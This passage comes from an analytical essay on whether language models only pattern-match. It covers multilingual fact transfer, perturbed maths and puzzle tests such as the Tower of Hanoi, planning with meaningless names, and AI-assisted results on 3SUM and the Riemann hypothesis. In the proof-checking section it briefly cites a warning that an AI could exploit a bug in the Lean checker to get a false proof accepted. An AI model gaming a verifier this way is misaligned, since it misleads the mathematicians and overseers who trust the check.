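| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 | 44.1 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 28.1 | 22.6 | 55.3 | 68.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |

The transfer score is the share of correct answers in the home language that are also correct in other languages. General unreliability also lowers the score. A model that got every question right half the time in every language would score only 50, even though the language made no difference. Bajpai and colleagues therefore compare how often a model gets each question right in the home language with how often it does so in other languages. With an adjusted score of 85, a model that gets a question right eight times out of ten in the home language gets it right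 about 6.8 times out of ten in other languages. By this measure, GPT-OSS-120B transfers facts nearly as well as Gemini 3 Flash but has far fewer facts to transfer.

On a test of school mathematics in 11 languages, the median adjusted score rose from 90 for older models to 97 for the best group of newer ones, so this gap has almost closed. Bajpai and colleagues may overstate the problem by describing progress on ECLeKTic as stalled, because the median rose from 65 to 75 when they divided the models only by the date of their training data.

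A shared script raised the adjusted score by about 17 points on ECLeKTic but made no clear difference in mathematics. This fits Blum and colleagues' theory, because the language a math problem is written in gives no clue to its answer. It also fits a simpler explanation, that most names look the same in languages that share a script. These scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

### When two languages disagree

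All these tests make models rely on memory, but many chatbots can search the web. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. They asked about facts more recent than the models' training data, so the models had to find the answers in the articles.

When only the non-English article contained the fact, the closed models, such as GPT-5.5, answered about equally well in either language. The three small open models scored 12 to 18 points lower on questions in English. This largely agrees with what Goldman and colleagues found when they put the original passage in the prompt.

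Ki and colleagues then changed the English article to contradict the other one, for example by giving a different date. Even the closed models now tended to follow the article in the language of the question. Further training reduced this preference by up to 61.5 percent. Without that training, two people who ask about the same event in different languages can get different dates, even though the model received both articles each time.

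## Failures on altered problems, in models and in people

Researchers can change the language of a question without changing its answer. They also change the names, numbers, wording or size of a problem. These tests apply the argument from fragile performance, and they probably provide the best behavioral evidence for the pattern-matching objection. If a model does worse after a change that keeps a problem's structure and makes it no harder, the model was relying at least partly on something other than the structure.

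### Small kiwis and base nine

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school math problems into templates and fills them with new names and numbers. The models of the time did somewhat worse when only the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65 percent. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones. A system that matches problems to familiar patterns would make this kind of mistake, because in school problems a phrase like "but five of them" usually introduces something to take away.

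A year earlier, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues had kept tasks the same but changed a background assumption, such as by asking for sums in base nine instead of base ten. In base nine, the second column counts nines instead of tens. To add 47 and 36, you add seven and six to get one nine and four ones, so you write 4 and carry 1. The answer is 84 instead of 83. GPT-4 was nearly perfect in base ten and much less accurate in base nine, although the procedure is the same. It still got some of the base-nine sums right, so it had learned more than a list of base-ten answers.

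The models in both studies are long out of date, but unfamiliar number systems caused trouble for later models too. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all of which write a chain of thought. All three made more errors when adding binary numbers than when adding decimal numbers of the same length. Binary addition is simpler, since each column has only 8 possible combinations of digits and carry, compared with 200 in decimal. The extra errors may come from lack of practice, or from losing one's place in a long row of 0s and 1s. Both explanations would also apply to people.

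### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known test of this kind changed only the size of a puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

To move n disks, the player first moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, then moves the n − 1 smaller ones on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves needed,

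M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks need 7 moves, 8 disks need 255, 10 disks need 1,023 and 15 disks need 32,767. The rule is the same at every size, so anyone who has grasped it needs only patience to add another disk.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They collected 25 attempts from each model at each size and checked every move with a simulator. On the smallest puzzles, models without a chain of thought did at least as well as reasoning models. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size (around seven or eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi), accuracy fell toward zero for both kinds of model.

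Two details were more troubling than the collapse itself. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. They also collapsed at about the same size when the prompt included a correct algorithm and they only had to carry it out.

Puzzles with shorter solutions also weren't always easier for the models. In the river-crossing puzzle, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so models may have seen few examples in training. If so, the models' success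 depended on how familiar a puzzle was, as we would expect if the objection were right.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed much of the collapse on the design of the tests. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) Each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write down, so 15 disks would take more than 300,000, while Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write at most 64,000. In someone else's attempt to repeat the test, a model had written that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short. The river crossings had a more serious flaw. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but the study still marked models wrong for not solving it.

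Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This is good evidence that the models could state the rule, but weaker evidence that they had worked it out, because the program is a standard exercise in programming courses.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and river crossings with six or more pairs. They pointed out, and Lawsen accepts, that the collapse comes well before the token limit. Lawsen argues that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. But a model that only stopped early would leave a correct, unfinished list of moves, and these lists contained illegal moves. With 10 disks, the first illegal move usually came within about the first 100 of the 1,023 moves, and with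 8 disks it came around the 40th of 255. The models also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which has a short solution.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both sides' claims on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the problem of length, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

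On solvable river crossings, though, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. The solution takes 197 crossings but is simple, because one pair can stay in the boat and take the others across one pair at a time. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work and the model has to search for one. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. Failing a small river crossing suggests that the model searches poorly. Failure on the Tower of Hanoi suggests a different problem, that the model cannot reliably carry out a rule it can state.

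### Small errors over many moves

Even a system that follows the right rule will often fail a long puzzle if it occasionally slips. If each move is right with probability p and the slips are independent, the chance of getting all T moves right is pᵀ. With p = 0.999, the system would solve the puzzle with 7 disks 88 percent of the time, with 10 disks 36 percent of the time and with 12 disks 2 percent of the time.

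Raju and Netrapalli found that this simple formula fits real models badly, and proposed another. In their account, a model's attention heads give slightly too much or too little weight to each earlier token. These errors add up over a long text until they push the model toward a wrong token. The formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When the second parameter is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

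a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Suppose r is 1 in 40,000. Accuracy would be 92 percent for 7 disks (which need 127 moves), 46 percent for 8, 14 percent for 9 and 4 percent for 10. It would fall this sharply even though the model works the same way throughout.

To test this on the Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli labeled ten disks in random order, so that a model could not recite a stored list of moves, and supplied a rule for choosing which disk to move. The rule is to write the number of the move in binary and count from the right to the first 1. Move 12 is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and it followed the predicted curve. Accuracy also followed the predicted curve on most of their other tasks, which included multiplying numbers and reversing lists.

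The clearest exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Its errors did not fit the curve until the prompt made it use one specified method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. People do this too, adding small numbers in their heads and large ones on paper.

A good fit does not prove that noisy attention is the cause. Raju and Netrapalli chose the two parameters separately for each task and model, and a different assumption about how errors build up fitted about equally well. Their account also doesn't obviously explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10 in the Apple study. Still, their account shows that a sudden collapse doesn't prove that a model never understood the puzzle.

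In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) rely on the opposite assumption, arguing that a system with a real algorithm would get worse gradually as puzzles grow, while one that matches patterns would collapse abruptly. They tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi and the river crossing. They report that performance fell abruptly on each puzzle, often by more than 50 percent, and that gains on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

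These results are evidence that models available in early 2026 still had such thresholds, though stronger models have come out since. But the abruptness doesn't show which of the two hypotheses is right, because the formula Utsho and colleagues give for the Tower of Hanoi, pᵀ, implies that the accuracy of a correct algorithm with rare slips also collapses abruptly. Their paper also contains a slip, in a worked solution to a puzzle about pouring water between two jugs, which stops one pour short of its target.

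### Planning with meaningless names

Changing the names in a problem is a better test of what a model relies on, because the solution stays the same length. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new planning tasks of eight kinds, such as delivering packages by truck. Another kind was Blocksworld, in which the planner rearranges stacks of blocks. It was also one of the four puzzles in the Apple study. The new Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks.

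The models received each task as a formal description of the objects, the permitted actions and the goal. In a second version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, so the models could no longer use names like "drive" or "truck" to infer what an action or object was for. The models had no tools, and a program checked their plans. The table shows how many tasks each model solved.

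| Model | Original names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The best conventional planning program solved 234 problems in either version, because it doesn't use the meanings of names. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its successes when the names were changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 6 percent. Someone who tested only GPT-4.1 could have concluded that language models need familiar words to plan, which may well have been true of that model.

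Gemini seems to have solved the renamed puzzles by planning from their descriptions, without relying on recognition. Its chains of thought often identified four of the eight kinds, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. But after the renaming, it solved seven fewer tasks on those kinds (97, down from 104) and also seven fewer on the four it never identified (134, down from 141). The small drops suggest that meaningful words still helped a little.

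The text adventure *The Gostak* is a less formal example. Its vocabulary is invented, and players type commands such as "doatch at droke about calbice". Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas report that language models without web access could not define the game's words before playing, but that a model worked out roughly correct meanings after playing for a while without human help. Familiarity with other text adventures surely helped, since the game's structure was the only thing the model could recognize.

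### Soup, stew and a stove

Irrelevant details can mislead people too, so being misled by them does not show that a system doesn't reason. Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 models short problems about everyday causes and effects, each with two possible answers. In one problem, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and participants say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The soup gets colder because it isn't on the stove, but both people and models tended to get this wrong. Both did well when the soup was on the stove.

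People got 71 percent of the answers right on average. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 percent and GPT-5.2 got 87. The model whose answers best matched people's, gemma-4-12b, got only 61 percent, where guessing would give 50. It tended to have trouble with the same kinds of problem as people, with a correlation of 0.89 across categories.

Changing a single word could greatly change people's answers. When coffee was on the table instead of soup, 79 percent correctly said it would get colder. When stew was on the table, fewer than 1 percent did. This gap is so large that some people may have been solving a different problem. Someone who turns on a stove near a stew is probably about to heat the stew, so it is sensible for a participant to assume that Ali will do so. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked only for the likelier of two answers.

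Inattention does not explain most of the errors. Later in the session, a second group retried the questions they had got wrong. They tended to repeat their errors and wrote justifications for them. People make similar errors with rules they know well. Lupyan found in 2013 that people who could state the rule for even numbers sometimes called 798 odd, and that many who got it right still thought 798 was "less even" than 400.

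Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the parts of models that produce these effects. For each problem, they wrote three variants that changed a relevant relation, such as "north" to "south", and three that changed an irrelevant detail, such as "painting" to "mountain". They patched activations from each variant into the original, one attention head at a time (they often call the heads neurons). They classed heads as content-sensitive if patching them affected the answer mostly when a detail changed, and as abstract if it did so mostly when the relation changed.

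The models contained both content-sensitive and abstract heads. When Studdiford and Lupyan disabled the most content-sensitive heads in gemma-4-12b, its answers quickly stopped resembling people's. Disabling the most abstract heads reduced the resemblance less than disabling heads at random. The same was true on average across 15 models. Part of the effect may come from the heads' location, because content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can disrupt all later processing.

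The result also concerns how closely models resemble people, not how well they reason. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people make. Studdiford and Lupyan did not examine these two models' attention heads, but they suggest that the models are also matching patterns, using learned abstractions better suited to the task. It is equally possible that the strongest models rely more on abstract heads than gemma-4-12b does.

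Content effects therefore don't distinguish pattern matchers from reasoners, unless people count as pattern matchers. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people are pattern matchers in everyday reasoning, and they think pattern matching is useful there because what happens next usually depends on the particular things involved. A critic can instead say that people can also reason in another way but didn't in this experiment.

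### Competence and performance

Someone who adds up a bill wrongly late at night still knows how to add. Linguists and psychologists call this knowledge "competence" and what the person does on a given occasion "performance". In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. A fair comparison has to consider the obstacles on each side, such as a model receiving the word "strawberry" in fragments.

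People often treat a person's error as a slip and a model's error as proof that it lacks the ability. Studdiford and Lupyan argue against dismissing the human errors as slips, because slips should be sporadic and these errors were consistent and predictable. But people can make consistent errors even on problems they are able to solve. An optical illusion makes two equal lines look unequal every time, even to someone who has measured them. Studdiford and Lupyan also note that people who get a problem wrong can reconsider it and see their mistake.

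A defender could use this distinction to dismiss any evidence against a model by calling every failure a slip. To avoid this, the defender has to identify what caused the failure and show that the model succeeds without it. Better notation or shorter texts should help if the model fails at the Tower of Hanoi because noise builds up over a long text, but they should make little difference if it fails because it has learned only small cases.

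### Rules, paper and programs

*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, acknowledges that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but argues that this is why we invented computers and calculators, and notes that an AI program solved the puzzle in 1957. On this view, a person who cares about the answer can write down the rule and follow it exactly instead of guessing. Studdiford and Lupyan largely agree that formal reasoning depends on learned procedures, diagrams, and pen and paper.

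A chain of thought already gives a model something like scratch paper, and without one the model is also limited to what it can compute in a single pass. The models in the Apple study had room to write tens of thousands of tokens, more than most people would use, but they still failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro also failed when it could work in short stages, so writing space alone was not enough for these models.

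Better notation helped in at least one case. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply numbers by first writing them as polynomials, so that 7,869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9 and each digit was labeled with its place. This way, Flash beat both its own earlier score and that of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. Evidently, Flash could do more of the multiplication than its first score showed, but had been losing track of the digits.

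Repetition can help even more. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system treats each move as a separate task and has repeated runs of a model vote on it. If a single run gets one move in 100 wrong and errors are independent, two out of three runs will agree on a wrong move at most about 3 times in 10,000, and more votes reduce the rate further. Voting could not have worked if the model had usually been wrong about single moves. But people designed the procedure and divided up the task, and a critic would want a reasoner to do that for itself.

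A model can avoid these slips by writing a program, which it can do without help. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools on purpose, comparing their test to an exam in which students have to integrate by hand. This makes sense for testing whether a model can carry out a long procedure itself, but less sense for testing whether it understands the procedure, since the same critics count it in people's favor that they use a calculator. A model that writes a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi may be recalling one, so its success on problems nobody has solved before is better evidence that it can find a method itself.

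Gemini 3.1 Pro took the planning tests without tools or voting. When random strings replaced the names, it wrote much longer chains of thought, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens, and solved nearly as many tasks as before. In Blocksworld it often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks, which is safe but takes more moves than necessary.

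## Results that were not in the training text

Putting every block on the table first is a well-known way to solve Blocksworld, so Gemini may have read about it. This kind of success is compatible with a milder version of the pattern-matching objection, in which models may solve new problems, but only by recombining ideas from their training data.

### New sentences, combinations and methods

If a language model can only recombine pieces of its training text, how serious that limit is depends on the size of the pieces. Most sentences a model writes are new, but that shows only that it isn't retrieving whole sentences. An n-gram model also writes new sentences, though many are nonsense.

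A new combination of known methods is more impressive when few combinations work. Suppose a field has 100 standard techniques, and a problem needs five of them in the right order. There are 10 billion possible sequences, so a system that solves the problem after a few thousand attempts must have some way of telling which are promising. Much of mathematics consists of such combinations, so a model that could only combine known methods could still do a lot of original research.

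If a model found a technique that its field did not have, that would refute the claim that models only recombine known techniques. A critic could still break the new technique into smaller, familiar parts, but anyone can do this to any proof. For example, Lean, a program that checks proofs written as code, accepts a step only if it follows from a few fixed rules and axioms, so every Lean proof recombines the same rules, whoever wrote it. Being limited to recombination is a real restriction when the pieces are as large as whole techniques, and experts can then compare a result with the earlier literature to see whether its technique is new.

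### Three numbers that add up to zero

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, 1, 2, 5, 9, the numbers −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. After decades of very small improvements, many researchers assumed that nobody could lower either exponent. They used these two assumptions, the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, to argue that many other problems were hard too.

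In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses, which had ruled out any exponent below 2 for 3SUM and below 3 for APSP. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. The savings have no practical use yet, because n^1.9992 is less than 2 percent smaller than n² even for a billion numbers, and the algorithm's fixed overhead is enormous. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that Claude discovered the algorithm, and that they then simplified, strengthened and explained it.

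The algorithm solves a problem about shared contacts. Take two large groups of N people each and a small group of D go-betweens. For a person from each large group, how many go-betweens know both? If X records who in the first group knows each go-between, and Y does the same for the second group, the answer for persons i and j is

(XY)[i, j] = Σₖ X[i, k] Y[k, j]

where k runs over the go-betweens. Suppose we want the answer for only N²/√D of the N² pairs. Working out each one separately takes D steps per pair, or N²√D in all. A fast method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 takes only slightly more than N² steps, but it computes every pair, including those nobody asked about. Claude's algorithm needs about N²/D^0.063 steps, fewer than there are pairs.

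Claude's algorithm does this by cutting down Coppersmith's method, which relies on a formula by Arnold Schönhage that computes two small matrix products at once with ten multiplications. Coppersmith applied the formula to blocks of numbers, then to blocks within those blocks, and so on. This gives a branching tree with the multiplications at its tips. Claude's algorithm visits only the tips that the wanted answers depend on. The number of tips visited stays small, even though each answer depends on many, because each answer has only one tip to itself and shares the others with many other answers.

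Schönhage's formula and Coppersmith's method were both more than 40 years old, and other researchers had already shown how to turn 3SUM and APSP into problems like this one. Alman and Vassilevska Williams present pruning the tree as the new idea. They had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. The result therefore mostly combines known methods in a new way, with one new technical step that experts had come close to finding.

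In 2019 Vassilevska Williams thought of using this approach to refute some related conjectures, and in 2023 her student Shyan Akmal wrote up their unsuccessful attempts in unpublished notes. To test how close they had come, she later gave the notes, Coppersmith's paper and the paper with the conjectures to two publicly available models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and told them not to use the internet. Both refuted the conjectures within half an hour. After one more prompt, both produced a fast algorithm of the kind needed for 3SUM and APSP. Without the notes, each model failed to refute the conjectures in three attempts.

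Although there were very few runs, they suggest that the public models could carry out the approach but couldn't think of it themselves. On this problem, "can only recombine known methods" was a fair description of those models but a poor one of the unreleased model that found the original proof, presumably without access to the notes. Vassilevska Williams believes Claude could succeed only because of her field's earlier work and intuitions. That is very likely true, and it would also have been true of a human who had finished the work.

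Other researchers understood the argument well enough to simplify it, and *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the Riemann hypothesis by imagining that each whole number x is prime with probability 1/ln(x). Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of the number of primes up to n. If the hypothesis is true, the actual number never differs from the estimate by much more than √n. When n is a trillion, √n is a million, and the estimate is about 38,000 higher than the actual count of 37,607,912,018.

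On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released the proof that he and Claude had found. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and about 17 million lines of uncommented Lean code, with no accompanying paper.

The argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a related problem, counting the solutions of certain equations in finite number systems. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeated ones, so (x − 2)³ has three zeros at 2. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated at least m times at each of the N solutions. Then

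mN ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m

and if m is large compared with d, there can't be many solutions. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by taking derivatives. But a whole number has no derivative, so nobody knew how to use the same trick on ordinary primes.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's note at length. Alpöge writes that he chose the line of attack, combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and guided the work to the right version of the full problem. This led them to consider a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, in which each link would play the role of one repetition of a zero. Claude proposed that for primes up to X the chain should have √X links, an idea Alpöge expects will make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Maier reads the note as crediting Claude with the chain itself,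 but the passage Mowshowitz quotes is clear only about the chain's length.

A substitute for repeated zeros that works on whole numbers would be a new method. Marcus wrote two days after the release that, so far as he had heard, the proof contained no new techniques or concepts. Number theorists will be able to judge this better once they have worked through the argument, since Alpöge admits he has not mastered large parts of it. Some of the ingredients may also come from recent work by other AI systems. The note's timeline starts on October 6, when OpenAI announced a result about Stepanov's method, and ends on November 16.

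### Checking the proof

Aaronson warned on the day of the release that some past bugs in Lean had allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug. He saw no sign that this had happened. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct after four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent programs confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several separately written checkers also accepted the proof, including two that are mathematically guaranteed not to accept a false one.

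Rubinstein ran similar checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also checked a shorter version that Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted on November 25. This version proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

### Why lookup can't explain it

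Nobody had written a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy. The training data would have included many failed proofs, since new attempts appear every year, and many papers that assume the hypothesis is true. If Claude had copied a failed proof, Lean would have rejected it because of the error.

Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had been working on a proof for over a decade. He released his manuscript early because of Alpöge's announcement, so it could hardly have been in Claude's training data. Mowshowitz adds that Masullo's approach is different, and that Masullo himself says the manuscript is far from ready.

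Blind search with a proof checker doesn't explain the result either, though the checker helped enormously. Volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results used along the way) in the original code. If each took 1,000 attempts, the whole proof would take 819 million, which is feasible, because Lean can check each lemma separately. If Lean could check only the finished proof, there would be 1,000^819,000 combinations to try. But Lean only determines whether a proof of a given lemma is valid, so Alpöge and Claude still had to work out which lemmas would lead to the Riemann hypothesis.

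Claude surely retrieved many parts of the proof. It must have learned about theta lifts and Stepanov's method from text, as Alpöge did, so it probably used lookup within the proof, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku looks up the last digit of a sum.

### Games without instructions

Both proofs belong to fields with a large literature. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, gives models much less to draw on. It consists of small, newly designed games without instructions, and players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. At launch, people could solve all of the games, while the best models scored under 1 percent. This result supported the view that models can't cope with situations unlike their training data.

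In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in a run that the ARC Prize Foundation verified, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3 percent. The software around a model can therefore make a large difference, but even the lower score is far above any from March.

A high score doesn't show that models now learn unfamiliar games the way people do, because developers may have trained them on similar games. Such practice would help people too. A model that had learned general strategies for exploring games would still have to work out each new game's rules, since it could not have read them anywhere.

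### The mathematician, the model and the checker

In his response to the Riemann proof, Marcus still argues that language models' performance is limited. He emphasizes Alpöge's guidance, as well as Lean and its library Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of formalized mathematics written by hundreds, if not thousands, of people over several years. Few other fields have anything comparable, and answers in biology, business or robotics are hard to check formally, so Marcus doubts that the success will carry over to them. He compares it to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by brute force and had little effect outside chess.

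This is a reasonable prediction, and people can test it as models take on those fields. But its premise is that ways to check answers are scarce, which would hold back any system that learns or searches by trial and error, so it is no reason to think that pattern matching is the problem. The comparison with Deep Blue is also strained, because Deep Blue was built only for chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write prose and software.

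The evidence for Marcus's point about human guidance is mixed. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but found a lesser new result, which Anthropic described as extending mathematicians' ideas. This supports Marcus's view that the later success needed Alpöge. With 3SUM, however, Alman and Vassilevska Williams became involved only after Claude had found the algorithm, so any guidance must have come from someone else.

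It is fair to give credit to the whole system of mathematician, model and checker. Mathematicians also rely on colleagues, libraries and software, and nobody concludes from this that they can't prove theorems. But the distinction matters to anyone who wants to know what a model can do without help. "Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis" invites the conclusion that Claude could prove the next famous conjecture without an Alpöge, and the evidence so far doesn't support that. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not decided whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules come from "a pre-AI era", as Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

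A list of AI's successes on famous problems does not give a success rate, because companies may publicize whichever problems turn out to be easy for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that this objection is weaker here, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the one whose solution would be a warning sign.

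### Training that goes beyond text

Defenders of the objection could also say that they were right about the models they had in mind. Stephanie Chan (2025), in *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers*, makes the strongest case that current models are different. Chan thinks Bender and Koller's arguments still have a lot of validity and that models lack grounding in some fundamental ways. But reinforcement learning is now a major part of training, and it accounted for half of Grok 4's training compute. Chan argues that reinforcement learning gives models goals, lets them try sequences of actions that never occurred in the text, and connects those actions to consequences through rewards.

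Suppose that, after training on text alone, a model would try a certain line of argument about once in 1,000 attempts, or ten times in 10,000. If a checker accepts those ten answers and rejects the rest, further training on these results makes that line of argument more likely, perhaps until the model tries it first. The model can then build on it. If the next step also has a one-in-1,000 chance, the model will now combine the two about once in 1,000 attempts, instead of about once in a million.

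Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", a move the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo had learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. It estimated that a human would have chosen the move about once in 10,000 times. A program that only imitated human players would rarely have played it, but AlphaGo had learned to choose moves that win.

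Reinforcement learning has its own limit, because it can only strengthen what a model already produces at least occasionally. If text training leaves the probability of an idea near zero, the model may never be rewarded for it. A critic could make this a testable objection by naming a kind of idea that models never produce and predicting that more training of the same sort won't help.

The objection is easier to defend if it is restricted to models trained only on text. It may even be true for some tasks, since models without further training failed completely at Lupyan and Yang's nonsense passages. But Claude and GPT-6.2 Astra had further training, so anyone who applies the objection to them needs a new argument.

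### A proof that people can't yet follow

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, make the different complaint that a proof should be something people can understand and share. In principle, a mathematician can read an ordinary proof and see why the theorem is true without having to trust anyone. Formal proofs have long been regarded as the ideal because a machine can check every step, but De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-generated ones may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

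Many mathematicians share the worry. According to Maier, nobody could explain the whole argument as of November 22, including Alpöge. The written version is also too long for anyone to read with care. Alpöge said it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Marcus repeated that figure, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called it a joke and that the real figure is about 60,000.

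This complaint doesn't imply a limit on what models can prove. De Toffoli and Duede themselves write that AI "is proving a lot of important mathematical conjectures", and their concern is what human readers gain from these proofs. The complaint also doesn't show that Claude didn't understand the proof, since people can write proofs that others can't follow.

The 3SUM result shows that an AI-generated proof can give people insight. Alman and Vassilevska Williams wrote their main section for nonexperts and avoided the field's technical language. Readers can now see why pruning the tree saves work, though that understanding came partly from the two experts needed to explain it.

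The Riemann proof will take longer. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. Rubinstein has started on a guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The 265-page draft of November 22 reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen smaller statements, which it doesn't yet prove.

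## How to tell a genuine limit from a rhetorical one

A genuine limit is a specific task that a specific kind of system cannot do, for a reason that others can test. A rhetorical limit sounds like a restriction but rules out no particular performance. For example, De Toffoli and Duede may be right about what readers lose when a proof is too long to read, but nobody could use their complaint to predict which theorems a model will fail to prove. To tell the two kinds of limit apart, it helps to ask which systems should fail at which task, what inside them causes the failure, whether anyone predicted it, what would remove it, and whether the same argument would also apply to people who plainly succeed.

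### Why "cannot" is harder to show than "can"

Suppose Kevin claims that he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, use this example to show how a test can mislead. One right answer may be luck. Kevin may get a perfect score because he has seen these vases before, or because he picks out the worn ones and the forgeries happen to be worn. Even if he has the skill, he may get a bad score because the lighting is poor.

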